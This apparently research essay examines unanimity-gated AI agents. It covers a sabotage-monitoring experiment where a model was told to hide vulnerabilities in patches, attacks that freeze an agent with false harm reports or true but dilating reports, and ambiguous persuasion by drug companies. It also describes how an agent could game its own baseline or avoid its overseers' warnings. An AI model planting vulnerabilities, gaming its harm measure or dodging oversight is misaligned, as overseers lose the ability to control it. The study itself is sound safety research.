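For example, if λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the excess over the target is at most 11/n, which is less than 4 percentage points after 300 steps.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software bugs. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each shown only four random files from the project, reviewed the patches. The baseline action was the patch with the least effort, which never had a planted vulnerability.

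| Method | Chosen patch has a planted vulnerability | Chosen patch passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate stays near or below its target mostly because of the feedback, so it is little evidence of the overseers' skill. λ rises after each harmful patch, and it would keep rising until the system chose only the baseline, even if the overseers were poor judges. Their skill affects how much useful work the system still does. At the 5 percent target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more of the bugs than it would have by always choosing the least-effort patch.

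The method did better in text-based adventure games with human labels for unethical acts. With a target of 10 percent, violations in one game fell from 21.5 to 10.9 percent, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In another game, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward.

An attacker can also use the feedback to freeze the system. With a target of 5 percent, a report of full harm raises λ by 0.95η, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.05η. One false report takes 19 harmless steps to undo, so an attacker who can file them more often than once every 20 steps can push λ up until the system always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reports average out over time but that deliberate ones may not.

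### Can the cautious reference point be moved?

Measuring from the most cautious action would help in the trading example. Tomorrow's baseline would be stopping the process, and a unanimity-gated agent would let it run only if all its models agreed. This works only if whoever defines the baseline recognises that stopping is safer than doing nothing. Overman and Bayati also allow "do nothing" as the baseline, in which case the process would keep running unless all the models agreed to stop it.

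The agent may also be able to influence the baseline directly. In the software test, the same model wrote all three patches, and the least-effort one was safe because the researchers never told the model to sabotage it. A model with its own reasons to plant a vulnerability could put one in the least-effort patch. The proof would then no longer apply, because it assumes that the baseline action is harmless, and a higher λ would push the system towards that patch.

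Overman and Bayati compared four ways of choosing the baseline, and the harm rate stayed between 9.8 and 11.1 percent, against a target of 10 percent. Three of the four used the overseers' scores, which depend on what the agent writes. But the agent wasn't trying to get a bad patch chosen as the baseline, so the test doesn't show whether the harm rate would stay near the target if it did try.

An agent can also move the baseline by changing its situation, because the method picks a new baseline action at every step. The software bugs were separate tasks, so an earlier patch couldn't affect a later baseline, but in the games an earlier action could. Harm in the games meant only the violations beyond those the least bad option would cause, so that the agent wouldn't be penalized when it had no good choice.

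Suppose an agent in such a game comes to a fork where taking either road is harmless. One road leads to a village where it can behave well, and the other to a siege where every option involves at least three violations. If the agent takes the second road and then commits three violations, its recorded harm is zero. The overseers could prevent this by scoring the two roads very differently at the fork, but only if they knew about the siege in advance.

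## A coin and a true report: how information makes an agent freeze

An agent usually loses control of its baseline after doing something, such as starting a process it won't stop. But a unanimity-gated agent can also freeze because somebody told it something true, even if its baseline and menu haven't changed. The cause is dilation, in which the agent's range of probabilities for an event widens whichever result of an inquiry it learns. A surprising result can leave any agent less sure, but in dilation every possible result does, and the agent can work this out before it hears one.

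### The standard case

Someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. All the agent's models give heads a probability of 0.5. The models disagree about an unrelated claim X, giving it probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. A person who has seen the coin and knows whether X is true then tells the agent whether the two match. They match if the coin shows heads and X is true, or if it shows tails and X is false.

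Take a single model, which gives X the probability x. Because the coin and the claim are independent, the model divides its probability like this:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | x/2 (match) | (1 − x)/2 (no match) |
| Tails | x/2 (no match) | (1 − x)/2 (match) |

The probabilities in the two matching cells add up to one half, whatever x is. If the agent hears "match", the probability of heads in this model is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x. If it hears "no match", the probability is 1 − x. Since x and 1 − x both range from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of heads can now be anywhere in that range, whichever report the agent hears.

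The philosopher Roger White used a similar puzzle in 2010 to argue against sets of probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it. Someone writes X on the heads side of a fair coin if X is true and on the tails side if it is false, then paints over the coin so nobody can see which side is heads. The coin lands with the X side up. White thought it absurd that someone who knows nothing about X should change their opinion about heads after seeing this. But the toss is strong evidence of heads for a person who is nearly sure X is true, and of tails for a person who is nearly sure it is false. Only a person who gives X a probability of exactly 0.5 learns nothing from it. The agent's models include all of these opinions about X.

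The agent can now take a bet that pays 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails, or do nothing and get 0. If h is the probability of heads, the bet's expected value is 3h − (1 − h), or 4h − 1. Before the report, this is +1 under every model, so the agent would accept. After the report, it ranges from −0.6 to +2.6 depending on the model, so the agent does nothing.

The person who sent the report told the truth and had no need to care whether it would be "match" or "no match". They could have decided to send it before the coin was tossed. Both reports would freeze the agent exactly when at least one model puts X at 0.25 or lower and another puts it at 0.75 or higher, because the agent takes the bet only if every model puts heads above 0.25. If the models' probabilities for X ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, "match" would freeze the agent, but "no match" would put heads between 0.4 and 0.9, and the agent would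 take the bet.

A similar case could arise in practice. Suppose an agent dispatches repair crews, and a fault is equally likely to be at the north or the south substation. The only free crew is in the north, and sending it gains 3 if the fault is there and loses 1 if not. A lamp in the control room lights up for a fault at one substation and stays dark for a fault at the other, but nobody wrote down which is which. The claim X is "lit means north". An agent whose models disagree about X will send the crew if it doesn't know whether the lamp is lit, and will freeze once it finds out.

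### What such a report can and cannot do

A report that has the same effect whatever it says can make the agent stay at its baseline, but it can't make the agent accept an option it would otherwise refuse. If an option beats the baseline under every model after each possible report, it also did so before the report, because each model's earlier estimate is a weighted average of its later ones. The agent would therefore have taken the option anyway. A sender who wants the agent to accept an option it would otherwise refuse has to depend on what the report says. This is somewhat reassuring, although a freeze can also keep an agent at a baseline that is doing harm.

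The report must also arrive before the agent accepts the bet. After that, the agent won't drop the bet, because dropping it would be a loss under every model that gives heads a probability above 0.25.

Nor does the report create any new disagreement. Before it, the two most extreme models differed by 0.8 over X and agreed about the coin. Afterwards they differ by 0.8 over both, and there is no event on which they differ by more. The report has carried their quarrel about X over to the coin. (*Distention*, which *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* introduces, is a separate effect in which evidence is sure to increase uncertainty of a global sort, and not only about one event.)

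### How accurate the report has to be

Suppose the sender is right with probability q, whether or not the coin and the claim match. "Match" can now come from a true match or from a mistake, so the probability of heads under a model with X at x becomes

**qx + (1 − q)(1 − x).**

For q above one half, this ranges from 0.9 − 0.8q at x = 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.8q at x = 0.9. "No match" gives the same range.

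| Accuracy q | Range for heads | Value of the bet | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0.5 | 1 | accepts |
| 0.7 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.36 to 1.64 | accepts |
| 0.8 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.04 to 1.96 | accepts |
| 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.78 | −0.12 to 2.12 | refuses |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 2.6 | refuses |

The bet fails when 0.9 − 0.8q falls to 0.25, which happens at q = 0.8125, so this attack needs a source that is right about 81 percent of the time. The accuracy needed rises with the payoff. If the bet paid 1.5 on heads, an accuracy of 0.625 would be enough, and if it paid 5, the sender would need about 0.92. If it paid more than 9, the agent would take it even after a perfect report, because its expected value would still be positive at a probability of 0.1.

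The agent will often be unsure how accurate a source is, which makes things worse. If its models combine every plausible value of x with every plausible accuracy, the agent freezes when even one of those accuracies is 0.8125 or more. A sender who guesses at random can therefore stop the agent, as long as the agent can't rule out that the sender is that accurate. The report doesn't help the agent judge the sender's accuracy, because "match" has a probability of one half under every model. A source that the agent knows to be wrong more than 81 percent of the time has the same effect as one that is right that often, since the agent can reverse what it hears.

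### When dilation happens

*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study of the effect. Its conditions concern how each model relates the event (here, heads) to each possible result of the inquiry (here, "match" and "no match"). Under a given model, the event and a result are positively correlated if the result raises the event's probability, negatively correlated if it lowers that probability, and independent if it leaves it unchanged.

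- Dilation is certain if, for every possible result, some model that gives the event its lowest starting probability has a negative correlation, and some model that gives it its highest starting probability has a positive one.
- Dilation requires that, for every possible result, each model that gives the event its lowest probability after that result has a negative correlation, and each model that gives it its highest has a positive one.
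- If the model set includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members, dilation also requires that, for every possible result, some model in the set makes the event and that result independent.

The coin example meets all of these conditions. Every model gives heads a starting probability of 0.5, so every model has both the lowest and the highest starting probability in the set. The report "match" lowers the probability of heads in models with x below 0.5, raises it in models with x above 0.5, and leaves it unchanged in the model with x at exactly 0.5. The report "no match" has the opposite effect.

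The condition that guarantees dilation is stricter than the ones dilation requires. For inquiries with only two possible results, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) closed this gap with an exact condition in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. Pedersen and Wheeler (2014) then claimed a general one in *Demystifying Dilation*, roughly that dilation occurs exactly when the models at and near the lowest probability after each result have negative correlations and those at and near the highest have positive ones. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) disproved this in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, using two models that give an event probabilities of 0.625 and 0.25. After one result the range is about 0.27 to 0.83, and after the other about 0.06 to 0.92. All the correlations have the signs the condition requires, but the first result raises the bottom of the range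 from 0.25 to 0.27, so this isn't dilation. The condition is still necessary, and the older results still hold.

The counterexample also shows which events a manipulator should target. To spread the models' estimates of an event, the models must disagree about which way a report points, and that disagreement must be large compared with their existing disagreement about the event itself. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found the same for sets built from two models. The best targets are therefore events on which the agent's models agree, ideally a fair coin. Options that look safe because all the models give the same estimate are the ones whose estimates a report can spread most.

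Dilation is also hard to rule out. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that if an agent's models disagree about the probability of even one event, and independent coins are available, then some event can be dilated. Suppose the models put the probability of X between 0.6 and 0.9, which is too high for a report on whether the fair coin matches X to dilate heads. A sender can toss a second coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. The claim "X is true and the second coin landed heads" then has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a report on whether the fair coin matches this claim dilates heads to that same range. The range is too narrow to stop the agent from taking a bet on heads that pays 3, but it stops the agent from taking one that pays 1.5 or less.

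In 1994 nobody had a measure of how often dilation affects the events people care about. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advised statisticians not to worry about it for the time being, but not to dismiss it either. That advice is reasonable for a statistician whose data come from nature, but less reassuring when somebody else chooses the inquiry. The next section covers senders who do this deliberately and an experiment on how people react.

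### Is the freeze a mistake about independence?

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the alarming examples of dilation are alarming only because they mishandle independence. If an event is independent of a report under every model, the report can't dilate it. White's puzzle is consistent with this rule, though it seems to break it because the coin and the claim are unrelated. The report is about whether the coin and the claim match, and under almost every model it is correlated with the coin. At x = 0.9, for example, "match" makes heads nine times as likely as tails.

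This much seems right, and it makes dilation less mysterious. The freeze remains, because the agent was reacting to exactly these correlations.

Their second, more ambitious step relies on the fact that with sets of probabilities, "irrelevant" can mean something weaker than "independent". A report is irrelevant to an event if it leaves the event's lowest and highest probabilities unchanged, and this can be true even if the event is relevant to the report. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation proper when the model set correctly represents what the agent knows about how events interact, and improper when it doesn't. For a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias (our example, with "the second coin lands heads" as X), they construct a set in which "match" is irrelevant to the fair coin, and conclude that the report shouldn't dilate the agent's estimate.

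A unanimity-gated agent has to give something up to treat the report as irrelevant to the coin. Suppose a model puts heads at 0.5 both before and after the report. Then "heads and X true" must be as likely as "tails and X false", and "heads and X false" as likely as "tails and X true". The two cases in which X is true therefore add up to exactly one half. So a model that updates in the ordinary way can't treat the report as irrelevant unless it puts X at 0.5. To avoid the freeze, the agent would have to throw out every model that puts X anywhere else, stop updating its models one by one, or keep differently constructed sets of models for different questions. Pedersen and Wheeler do the last of these, and they say that the set they use for the effect of "match" on the coin can't be built in the same way as the set for the effect of the coin on "match".

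Even then, the sender can swap the two, because on their account learning how the fair coin landed does dilate the probability of a match, from 0.5 to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The sender offers a bet that pays 3 on a match and costs 1 otherwise, and truthfully tells the agent that the coin landed heads. With X between 0.1 and 0.9, the bet's expected value is again between −0.6 and +2.6.

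Pedersen and Wheeler also accept dilation outright in another example. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Learning the second result widens the probability that the first toss landed heads from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0 and 1, and they call this reasonable. The lamp with unrecorded wiring could be modelled the same way. I don't think their argument removes the freeze for an agent that keeps one set of models and updates each by the usual rule.

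### Who decides when to offer the bet

Pedersen and Wheeler support their treatment of "match" with a betting game. A player repeatedly guesses whether a hidden fair coin shows heads. The player wins or loses one euro on each guess, but only if the hidden coin matches a second coin whose bias the opponent chose. If the player guesses by tossing another fair coin, and so acts as though heads still had a probability of 0.5, their expected loss is zero whatever the bias. If the player guesses in any other way, an opponent who knows this can choose a bias that will bankrupt them.

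The agent in our example can't choose a side, so the result depends on when it gets the offer. If it gets the offer whatever the report is, the bet is worth 1 on average for every x. Half the time the report is "match" and the bet is worth 4x − 1, and the other half it is "no match" and the bet is worth 4(1 − x) − 1. An agent that always accepts therefore gains 1 per round in the long run.

Suppose instead that the person offering the bet knows X is false and makes the offer only after "match". Every match then means tails, so an agent that always accepts loses 1 each time. Freezing is the right response, and requiring the model with x = 0.1 to agree protects the agent. The report and the bet are the same as before, but the right decision is the opposite because someone who knows more than the agent controls the offer.

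### When free information is bad

The coin example conflicts with a well-known result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published an argument that it is always worth getting free, relevant information before making a decision, at least in expectation. Pedersen and Wheeler call this Good's Principle in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (2015), and trace the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a theorem by Leonard Savage.

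An agent with one probability function could always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway. After each result, it picks whatever is then best, which is at least as good as its original choice. Averaged over the results, it does at least as well as it would have without the information, and better if some result would change its choice. This assumes that the agent will maximise expected utility later, that its preferences won't change, and that it will update by the usual rule.

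A unanimity-gated agent violates the first assumption. After the report, each model favors a different action, so the agent falls back on its baseline. The table gives the expected result under every model, as the agent would calculate it before the report, assuming that the offer stands regardless.

| What the agent will learn before deciding | What it will do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | accept | 1 |
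| Whether X is true | accept | 1 |
| Whether the coin and X match | refuse | 0 |
| Both | accept if the coin shows heads | 1.5 |

So the agent would rather not hear the report, and if it foresees that it will freeze, it will give up anything less than 1 to avoid hearing it. The report does harm because the agent hears it without learning the truth about X. Combined with that truth, the report reveals the coin and is worth an extra 0.5.

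In Pedersen and Wheeler's example, a bet pays one dollar if the coin and the claim match and loses one dollar if they don't. The alternative is a certain loss of 50 cents. Before the coin's result is known, the bet is worth 0, so it is the better choice. Afterwards it is worth between −80 and +80 cents, so an agent that judges each option by its worst case takes the certain loss, whichever way the coin landed. A unanimity-gated agent is stuck with the certain loss only if that is its default, so the report does no harm if the default is the bet.

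Whether this counts against an agent depends on which principle one is willing to give up. Pedersen and Wheeler report that worst-case rules sometimes require an agent to turn down free information, while a rule that allows any option that is best under at least one model permits refusing it but never requires this. With a suitable tie-breaker, the second rule respects Good's Principle. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld would reject the worst-case rule and keep dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler don't think Good's Principle is an obvious requirement of rationality, because it rests on strong assumptions about what the agent will believe, want and do later. Either way, others can exploit an agent that does worse after hearing the truth, which is a practical problem for whoever builds it.

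### Committing to a plan before the report

The simplest defence is for the agent to choose a plan before it hears the report. The plan "take the bet, whatever the report turns out to be" is worth 1 under every model, so the agent adopts it. If that plan then serves as its baseline, the report won't make the agent abandon the bet, because the models don't all agree on abandoning it. The agent also still has the information in case it later learns whether X is true.

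This also answers another of White's objections. He argued that if the agent knows its range for heads will be wide whatever it hears, the range should be wide already. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two sets of models the agent could end up with are different, even though their ranges are identical. The model with x = 0.1 puts heads at 0.1 after "match" and at 0.9 after "no match", which averages to 0.5. The ranges alone don't show this, but a plan made beforehand takes it into account.

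The defence works only if the agent knows about the offer before the report arrives, and a sender who controls the timing can prevent this. The plan is also worth 1 only if the offer doesn't depend on the report. If the agent suspects that it will get the offer only after "match", the plan is worth (4x − 1)/2, which is negative at x = 0.1, so the agent shouldn't commit.

A commitment that keeps distracting reports from stopping the agent also makes it ignore some good warnings. Suppose the agent has committed to the bet and someone who claims to have seen the coin says that it shows tails. If this person is right 90 percent of the time under every model, the bet is worth −0.6 and the agent drops it. If the person is only guessing under some models, the bet is still worth 1 under those models, and the agent goes ahead. An agent with no plan would have refused the bet after the same warning.

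### Declining the report

An agent that can't commit to an option may prefer not to receive some information. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention that Weichselberger and Pöhlmann noticed dilation in an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. The agent could apply this suggestion by checking, before it opens a message or queries a source, whether every possible answer would make it refuse an option it would otherwise take. If so, it would decide first or not ask.

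Refusing information only works when the agent has to request it. The agent can't undo reading an email, and a sender can put the report in the same message as the offer. Refusing also loses information that might become useful, whereas an agent with a plan can receive it safely.

A more serious problem is that a far-sighted agent of this kind also has a reason to avoid warnings from its overseers. If an overseer sends an alert that half the agent's models treat as a sign of danger and the other half as a false alarm, reading it would freeze the agent, which may be just what the overseer wants. But if every model predicts that the agent will do worse when frozen, every model also rates not reading the alert as an improvement. The designer would therefore have to make sure that the agent can't decline messages from its overseers.

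### Other ways of updating

The agent could also handle the report differently after receiving it. As Pedersen and Wheeler describe it, the philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory always uses the most precise estimate available. Here that would keep heads at 0.5, but the theory conflicts with the usual rule for updating. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that an agent should first work out whether updating a given belief on a given piece of evidence is worthwhile. Pedersen and Wheeler object that this requires probabilities about probabilities, which are hard to interpret.

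Any rule that leaves the probability of heads at 0.5 removes the agent's protection against a seller who makes offers selectively. The agent also has to remember the report. If it hears "match", discards the report, and then learns that X is false, it still takes the bet and loses 1, even though the coin certainly shows tails.

Discarding models that the evidence makes unlikely, as some proposals and the agent of Cohen and Hutter in the first section do, doesn't help either. "Match" has a probability of one half under every model, so the report is no evidence for or against any of them, and none of them is dropped from the set.

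A designer might instead choose a model set that can't dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that, for models clustered around a uniform distribution, the only immune sets are those in which no possibility is more than some fixed number of times as likely as any other. With a limit of nine, applying this to the four cells of the coin example gives heads a range of 0.1 to 0.9 before any report arrives. The report can't widen that range, but the agent already refuses the bet, which is what the attacker wanted. They also show that the immunity fails once the agent accepts that some independent coin is fair.

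The frozen agent can still try to find out whether the disputed claim X is true. Once it has heard "match", it knows that if X is true, the coin shows heads and the bet will pay 3, and that if X is false, it should refuse. Finding out is worth 3x, which is at least 0.3 under every model, so the agent should pay up to that much to do it. In the control room, someone could test the lamp. A sender who expects this will choose a claim that is hard to check. If the agent gets to see how the coin landed, the sender will also need a new claim each time, because a true "match" followed by heads reveals that X is true.

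## Messages made ambiguous on purpose: a persuasion model and an experiment

To freeze an agent with a true report about a coin, the sender needed a claim on which the agent's models already disagreed. A sender who controls how a message is produced can instead create the disagreement by hiding what the message means. Economists have worked out when this benefits the sender, and have tested whether people react as the theory requires.

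### Persuasion with a known rule

The standard model of persuasion comes from a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Before learning anything about the state of the world, a sender commits to a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates its beliefs by Bayes's theorem and picks the option with the highest expected value. The sender influences the receiver only through the design of the rule.

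*Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018; journal version 2019) gives the example of a drug company that wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. Suppose an effective treatment is worth 10 to the physician and an ineffective one 0. The brand-name drug always works but costs 4 more, so it is worth 6. The generic works with probability 0.8, so it is worth 8, and the physician prescribes it. She would switch only if the generic's chance of failure rose from 0.2 to 0.4.

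The company commissions a study with a published rule. If the generic is ineffective, the study always reports "ineffective". If the generic is effective, the study still reports "ineffective" 37.5 percent of the time. The physician then sees "ineffective" half the time, and when she does, the chance that the generic is ineffective is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. This makes her indifferent between the two drugs, and the model assumes that she then chooses the company's, so the company sells its drug half the time. No published rule does better, because the chance that the generic is ineffective has to average 0.2 over all the messages. The physician gets 8 on average, the same as without the study.

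### Hiding the rule

Now the company prepares two rules. Under one, the study reports the truth, and under the other, it reports the opposite. A third party picks the rule by drawing a ball from an urn whose mixture nobody knows, and neither the company nor the physician learns which rule was picked.

The physician updates under each rule separately. If she reads "ineffective", the generic is certain to fail under the truthful rule and certain to work under the reversed one. If she reads "effective", it is the other way round. Either message therefore widens her probability that the generic works from exactly 0.8 to a range from 0 to 1. Beauchêne and colleagues assume that she judges each option by its worst case, which is 0 for the generic and 6 for the brand. She therefore prescribes the brand whatever she reads, so the company now sells its drug every time and her average payoff falls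 from 8 to 6.

A company might publish test results but stay vague about how it produced the data. Beauchêne and colleagues mention a dinner that the drug maker Merck sponsored for health professionals in Ontario in 2014, where one theme was whether generics are really equal.

They show that two rules are always enough. If the sender's favourite option is also the one with the best worst case for the receiver, the sender can get it every time. The sender can sometimes also gain when the favourite is risky. In their second example, the company sells both a new drug and a reputable old one, and a competitor sells a generic. The company's payoff is 1 if the physician prescribes the new drug, 0 for the old one and −1 for the generic.

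| Physician's payoff | New drug is poor | New drug is good |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's generic | 3 | −1 |
| Old drug | 2 | 2 |
| New drug | −1 | 3 |

The new drug is equally likely to be good or poor. The physician prescribes it if her estimate of the chance that it is good is at least 3/4, and turns to the competitor if her estimate is below 1/4. With a known rule, the company does best by leaving her estimate at 3/4 half the time and at 1/4 the other half, which is worth 1/2 to the company.

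The company would like to use a blunter rule, which raises her probability that the new drug is good to 3/4 two thirds of the time and lowers it to 0 otherwise. Used alone, this rule backfires, because at 0 she would choose the competitor's generic. But if she can't tell whether the bad message came from the blunt rule or the original one, the probability could be either 0 or 1/4. At 1/4 the generic is worth only 2, the same as the old drug, so she stays with the old drug. The company now gets 2/3 under the blunt rule.

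The company still gets only 1/2 if the urn picks the original rule, so a company that judges its prospects by the worst case has gained nothing so far, as Ivanov (2018) points out in discussion slides also called *Ambiguous Persuasion*. Beauchêne and colleagues fix this with synonyms, which are different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of probabilities. Suppose the company can write in English or French, and the urn picks one of two plans. Under the first plan, the company uses the blunt rule in English 99 percent of the time and the original rule in French otherwise. Under the second, it uses the blunt rule in French 99 percent of the time and the original rule in English otherwise. In either language, the physician still can't tell which rule produced the message. The company now sells the new drug about 66.5 percent of the time, whichever plan the urn picks.

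### The same study and an agent that needs unanimity

Suppose a unanimity-gated agent replaces the physician in the first example. Its model set contains one model for each rule the company might be using, and its baseline is the drug the clinic prescribes now.

| Who decides | Drug prescribed now | No study | Best known rule | Hidden rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case physician | either | generic | brand half the time | brand always |
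| Unanimity-gated agent | brand | generic | brand half the time | brand always |
| Unanimity-gated agent | generic | generic | brand just under half the time | generic always |

If the clinic currently prescribes the brand, hiding the rule works as well as it did on the physician. Without the study, the generic is worth 8 under every model, so the agent switches to it. After either message, the generic is worth 0 under one model, so the agent stays with the brand.

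If the clinic prescribes the generic, the company gains nothing by hiding the rule. The agent switches away from the generic only after a message that puts the generic's chance of failure above 0.4 under every model. Such messages occur less than half the time under any one rule, so no combination of rules can beat an ordinary study. The worst-case physician is easier to persuade, because she has no baseline and an ambiguous message leads her to choose the safest option.

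So ambiguity directly benefits a sender who likes the agent's current baseline, and this sender needs neither a good argument nor a good product. The two rules don't have to be exact opposites. It is enough for one model to treat the study as right at least 73 percent of the time and another to treat it as wrong at least 73 percent of the time. A sender who wants the agent to move can still use ambiguity to block moves in the wrong direction. In the three-drug example, an agent with the old drug as its baseline behaves almost exactly as the physician did, and the hidden rule stops it from switching to the competitor.

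### Receivers who plan ahead

The physician in these examples makes a new decision after each message. According to *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, a 2019 working paper, her choices are in general not the ones she would have made beforehand. In the drug example, she would have chosen beforehand to prescribe the generic whatever the study reported.

*Ambiguous Persuasion: An Ex-Ante Formulation* (2020) assumes that the receiver makes such a plan and keeps to it, and that both sides judge by the worst case. The sender then gains nothing from ambiguity, because any plan that is best against a set of rules is also best against some single mixture of them. The sender could have announced that mixture openly and done at least as well.

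Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, keep the planning receiver but allow milder aversion to ambiguity. They prove that the sender never gains from ambiguity if the receiver has only two options. With three or more, the sender sometimes gains, and the receiver can too. In their example, a regulator designs a stress test of the banks for an investor choosing among three investments, one of which is a speculation the regulator wants to prevent. If the investor follows the regulator's recommendations, a fully informative test is worth 1.5 to each of them and an uninformative one 0.5. The regulator can use the informative test only three quarters of the time, because if it did so more often, the investor would respond to a bad result by speculating. That mixture is worth 1.25 to each.

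If an ambiguous source decides which test runs, a cautious investor acts as though the worse test were more likely than it is. The regulator can then run the better test more than three quarters of the time without setting off the speculation, and both the regulator and the investor do better. Lang and Wasser (2026) show in *Benefits and Challenges of Ambiguous Product Information* that ambiguity can also lead a seller to change the price, and that both buyer and seller can benefit.

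A unanimity-gated agent that knows about the choice beforehand has the same protection in the drug example. The plan "prescribe the generic whatever the study reports" is worth 8 under both rules, so the agent adopts it, just as it could commit to the coin bet in the previous section.

### What people do with ambiguous messages

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested whether people react as Beauchêne and colleagues' physician does. They recruited 91 Princeton undergraduates and analysed 89, excluding two who repeatedly chose a clearly worse option, such as a chance of $20 over a certain $20.

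1. Each subject picked a colour and valued a bet paying $20 if a ball of that colour came out of an urn. The urn held 50 balls of each of two colours. To measure the value, the researchers asked subjects to choose between the bet and a list of sure amounts rising from $0 to $20.
2. For a new urn of the same kind, the computer drew the ball and then drew a chip from a bag of two colours in unknown proportion. If the chip was one colour, the computer reported the ball's true colour. If it was the other, it reported the wrong one. Subjects clicked to acknowledge the message, chose a colour and valued the bet again.
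3. Subjects also stated whether they would give up part of the prize to get such a message, or to avoid it.
4. They valued a bet on an urn of unknown composition. Those who valued it less than the 50/50 bet counted as averse to ambiguity, and those who valued it more as seeking it.

Like the report about the coin, the message should dilate the chance of either colour, whichever colour it reports. If the chance that the message is true could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, then after hearing it, the chance that the reported colour is right could also be anything in that range. A risk-neutral person who judges by the worst case should then value the bet at $4 instead of $10, and should be willing to pay to avoid the message. Someone who seeks ambiguity should value the bet more after hearing the message.

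| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Predicted change | Lowered | No change | Raised | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | lower | 31% | 57% | 11% | −$0.56 |
| Neutral | 37 | none | 3% | 68% | 30% | +$0.60 |
| Seeking | 17 | higher | 12% | 29% | 59% | +$2.20 |

Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuation. About half were indifferent to the message, and 37 percent would have paid to avoid it. Subjects who were more averse did not cut their valuations by more, once the researchers excluded two outliers who had valued the original 50/50 bet at $18.50. The ambiguity seekers reacted as predicted, but there were only 17 of them. The published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (2023), reports the same pattern.

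This is fairly strong evidence that most people don't dilate in this setting, and weaker evidence that nobody does. Eleven of the 35 averse subjects lowered their valuations and four raised them. Some of those eleven decreases may be noise, since a subject who happened to overvalue the first bet would look averse and would also seem to lower the valuation later. The researchers note that this flaw biases the design towards finding the predicted drop, yet most subjects didn't show one.

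Shishkin and Ortoleva give two possible explanations. People may choose a plan before seeing the message and carry it out, as in the models with planning receivers. Or they may update in the usual way but decline to process messages that could only hurt them. Many subjects did react when ambiguity could help them, so they weren't simply inattentive.

A later experiment had a similar result, though it is a less direct test. Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, asked 66 Japanese undergraduates to value a bet on a draw from an urn of unknown composition, and then a bet on a second draw after the first ball had been replaced. The ambiguity-averse subjects should have valued the second bet less, but the relationship ran the other way. In a follow-up experiment, subjects reported feeling more confused after a second observation than after the first, which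 the researchers take as indirect evidence of dilation. Changes in value are harder to interpret here than in the Princeton experiment because a drawn ball is also evidence about what the urn contains.

Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) found that ambiguous messages changed the behaviour of subjects who were good at ordinary Bayesian updating, partly because those subjects wanted to reduce the ambiguity. The experiment also used an informative message, so it doesn't test dilation itself. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Larry Epstein and Yoram Halevy report that people depart further from Bayes's rule when they don't know how accurate a signal is.

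### An agent that follows the rule exactly

The laboratory results suggest that the drug company's trick is less dangerous for physicians than the theory predicts. But an agent programmed to update every model by Bayes's rule and then require unanimity would still freeze whenever the theory predicts it. A designer could copy what people seem to do by having the agent plan ahead or skip harmful messages, but an agent allowed to skip messages could also skip its overseers' warnings.

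The agent can tell in advance that a source would freeze it, but it is harder to tell whether the source is vague on purpose. A careless laboratory that lost its records leaves the agent with the same two models as a company that hid them. One clue is motive, because the company profits from the freeze and the laboratory doesn't. Another is a refusal to disclose a rule that the source must know.

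Proving that the company was vague on purpose would not by itself end the freeze, because it doesn't reveal which rule the company used. Such proof may justify ignoring the message if the company would have been equally vague whatever the generic was like. That is true in the example, because the company always wants to sell the brand. But some sources are vague only when something is wrong. For example, if a regulator gives evasive answers about a drug only while investigating deaths, those answers are a warning about the drug.

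The agent can also look at how often each message comes up. A truthful study reports "ineffective" for about 20 percent of generics of this kind, and a reversed study for about 80 percent. If the same rule applies to ten drugs and eight of the reports are "ineffective", those reports are 4,096 times as likely under the reversed rule. With only one message, the agent could use maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the models that make the message most likely. It would keep the reversed rule after "ineffective" and the truthful rule after "effective". It would prescribe the generic in both cases and get 8 on average.

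The company can avoid this by returning to its ordinary study and hiding only whether the two labels have been swapped. Each message then appears half the time under both models, so the agent learns nothing from the frequencies. The generic's chance of failure is 0 under one model and 0.4 under the other. At 0.4 the generic is worth 6, which is no better than the brand, so the agent stays with the brand.

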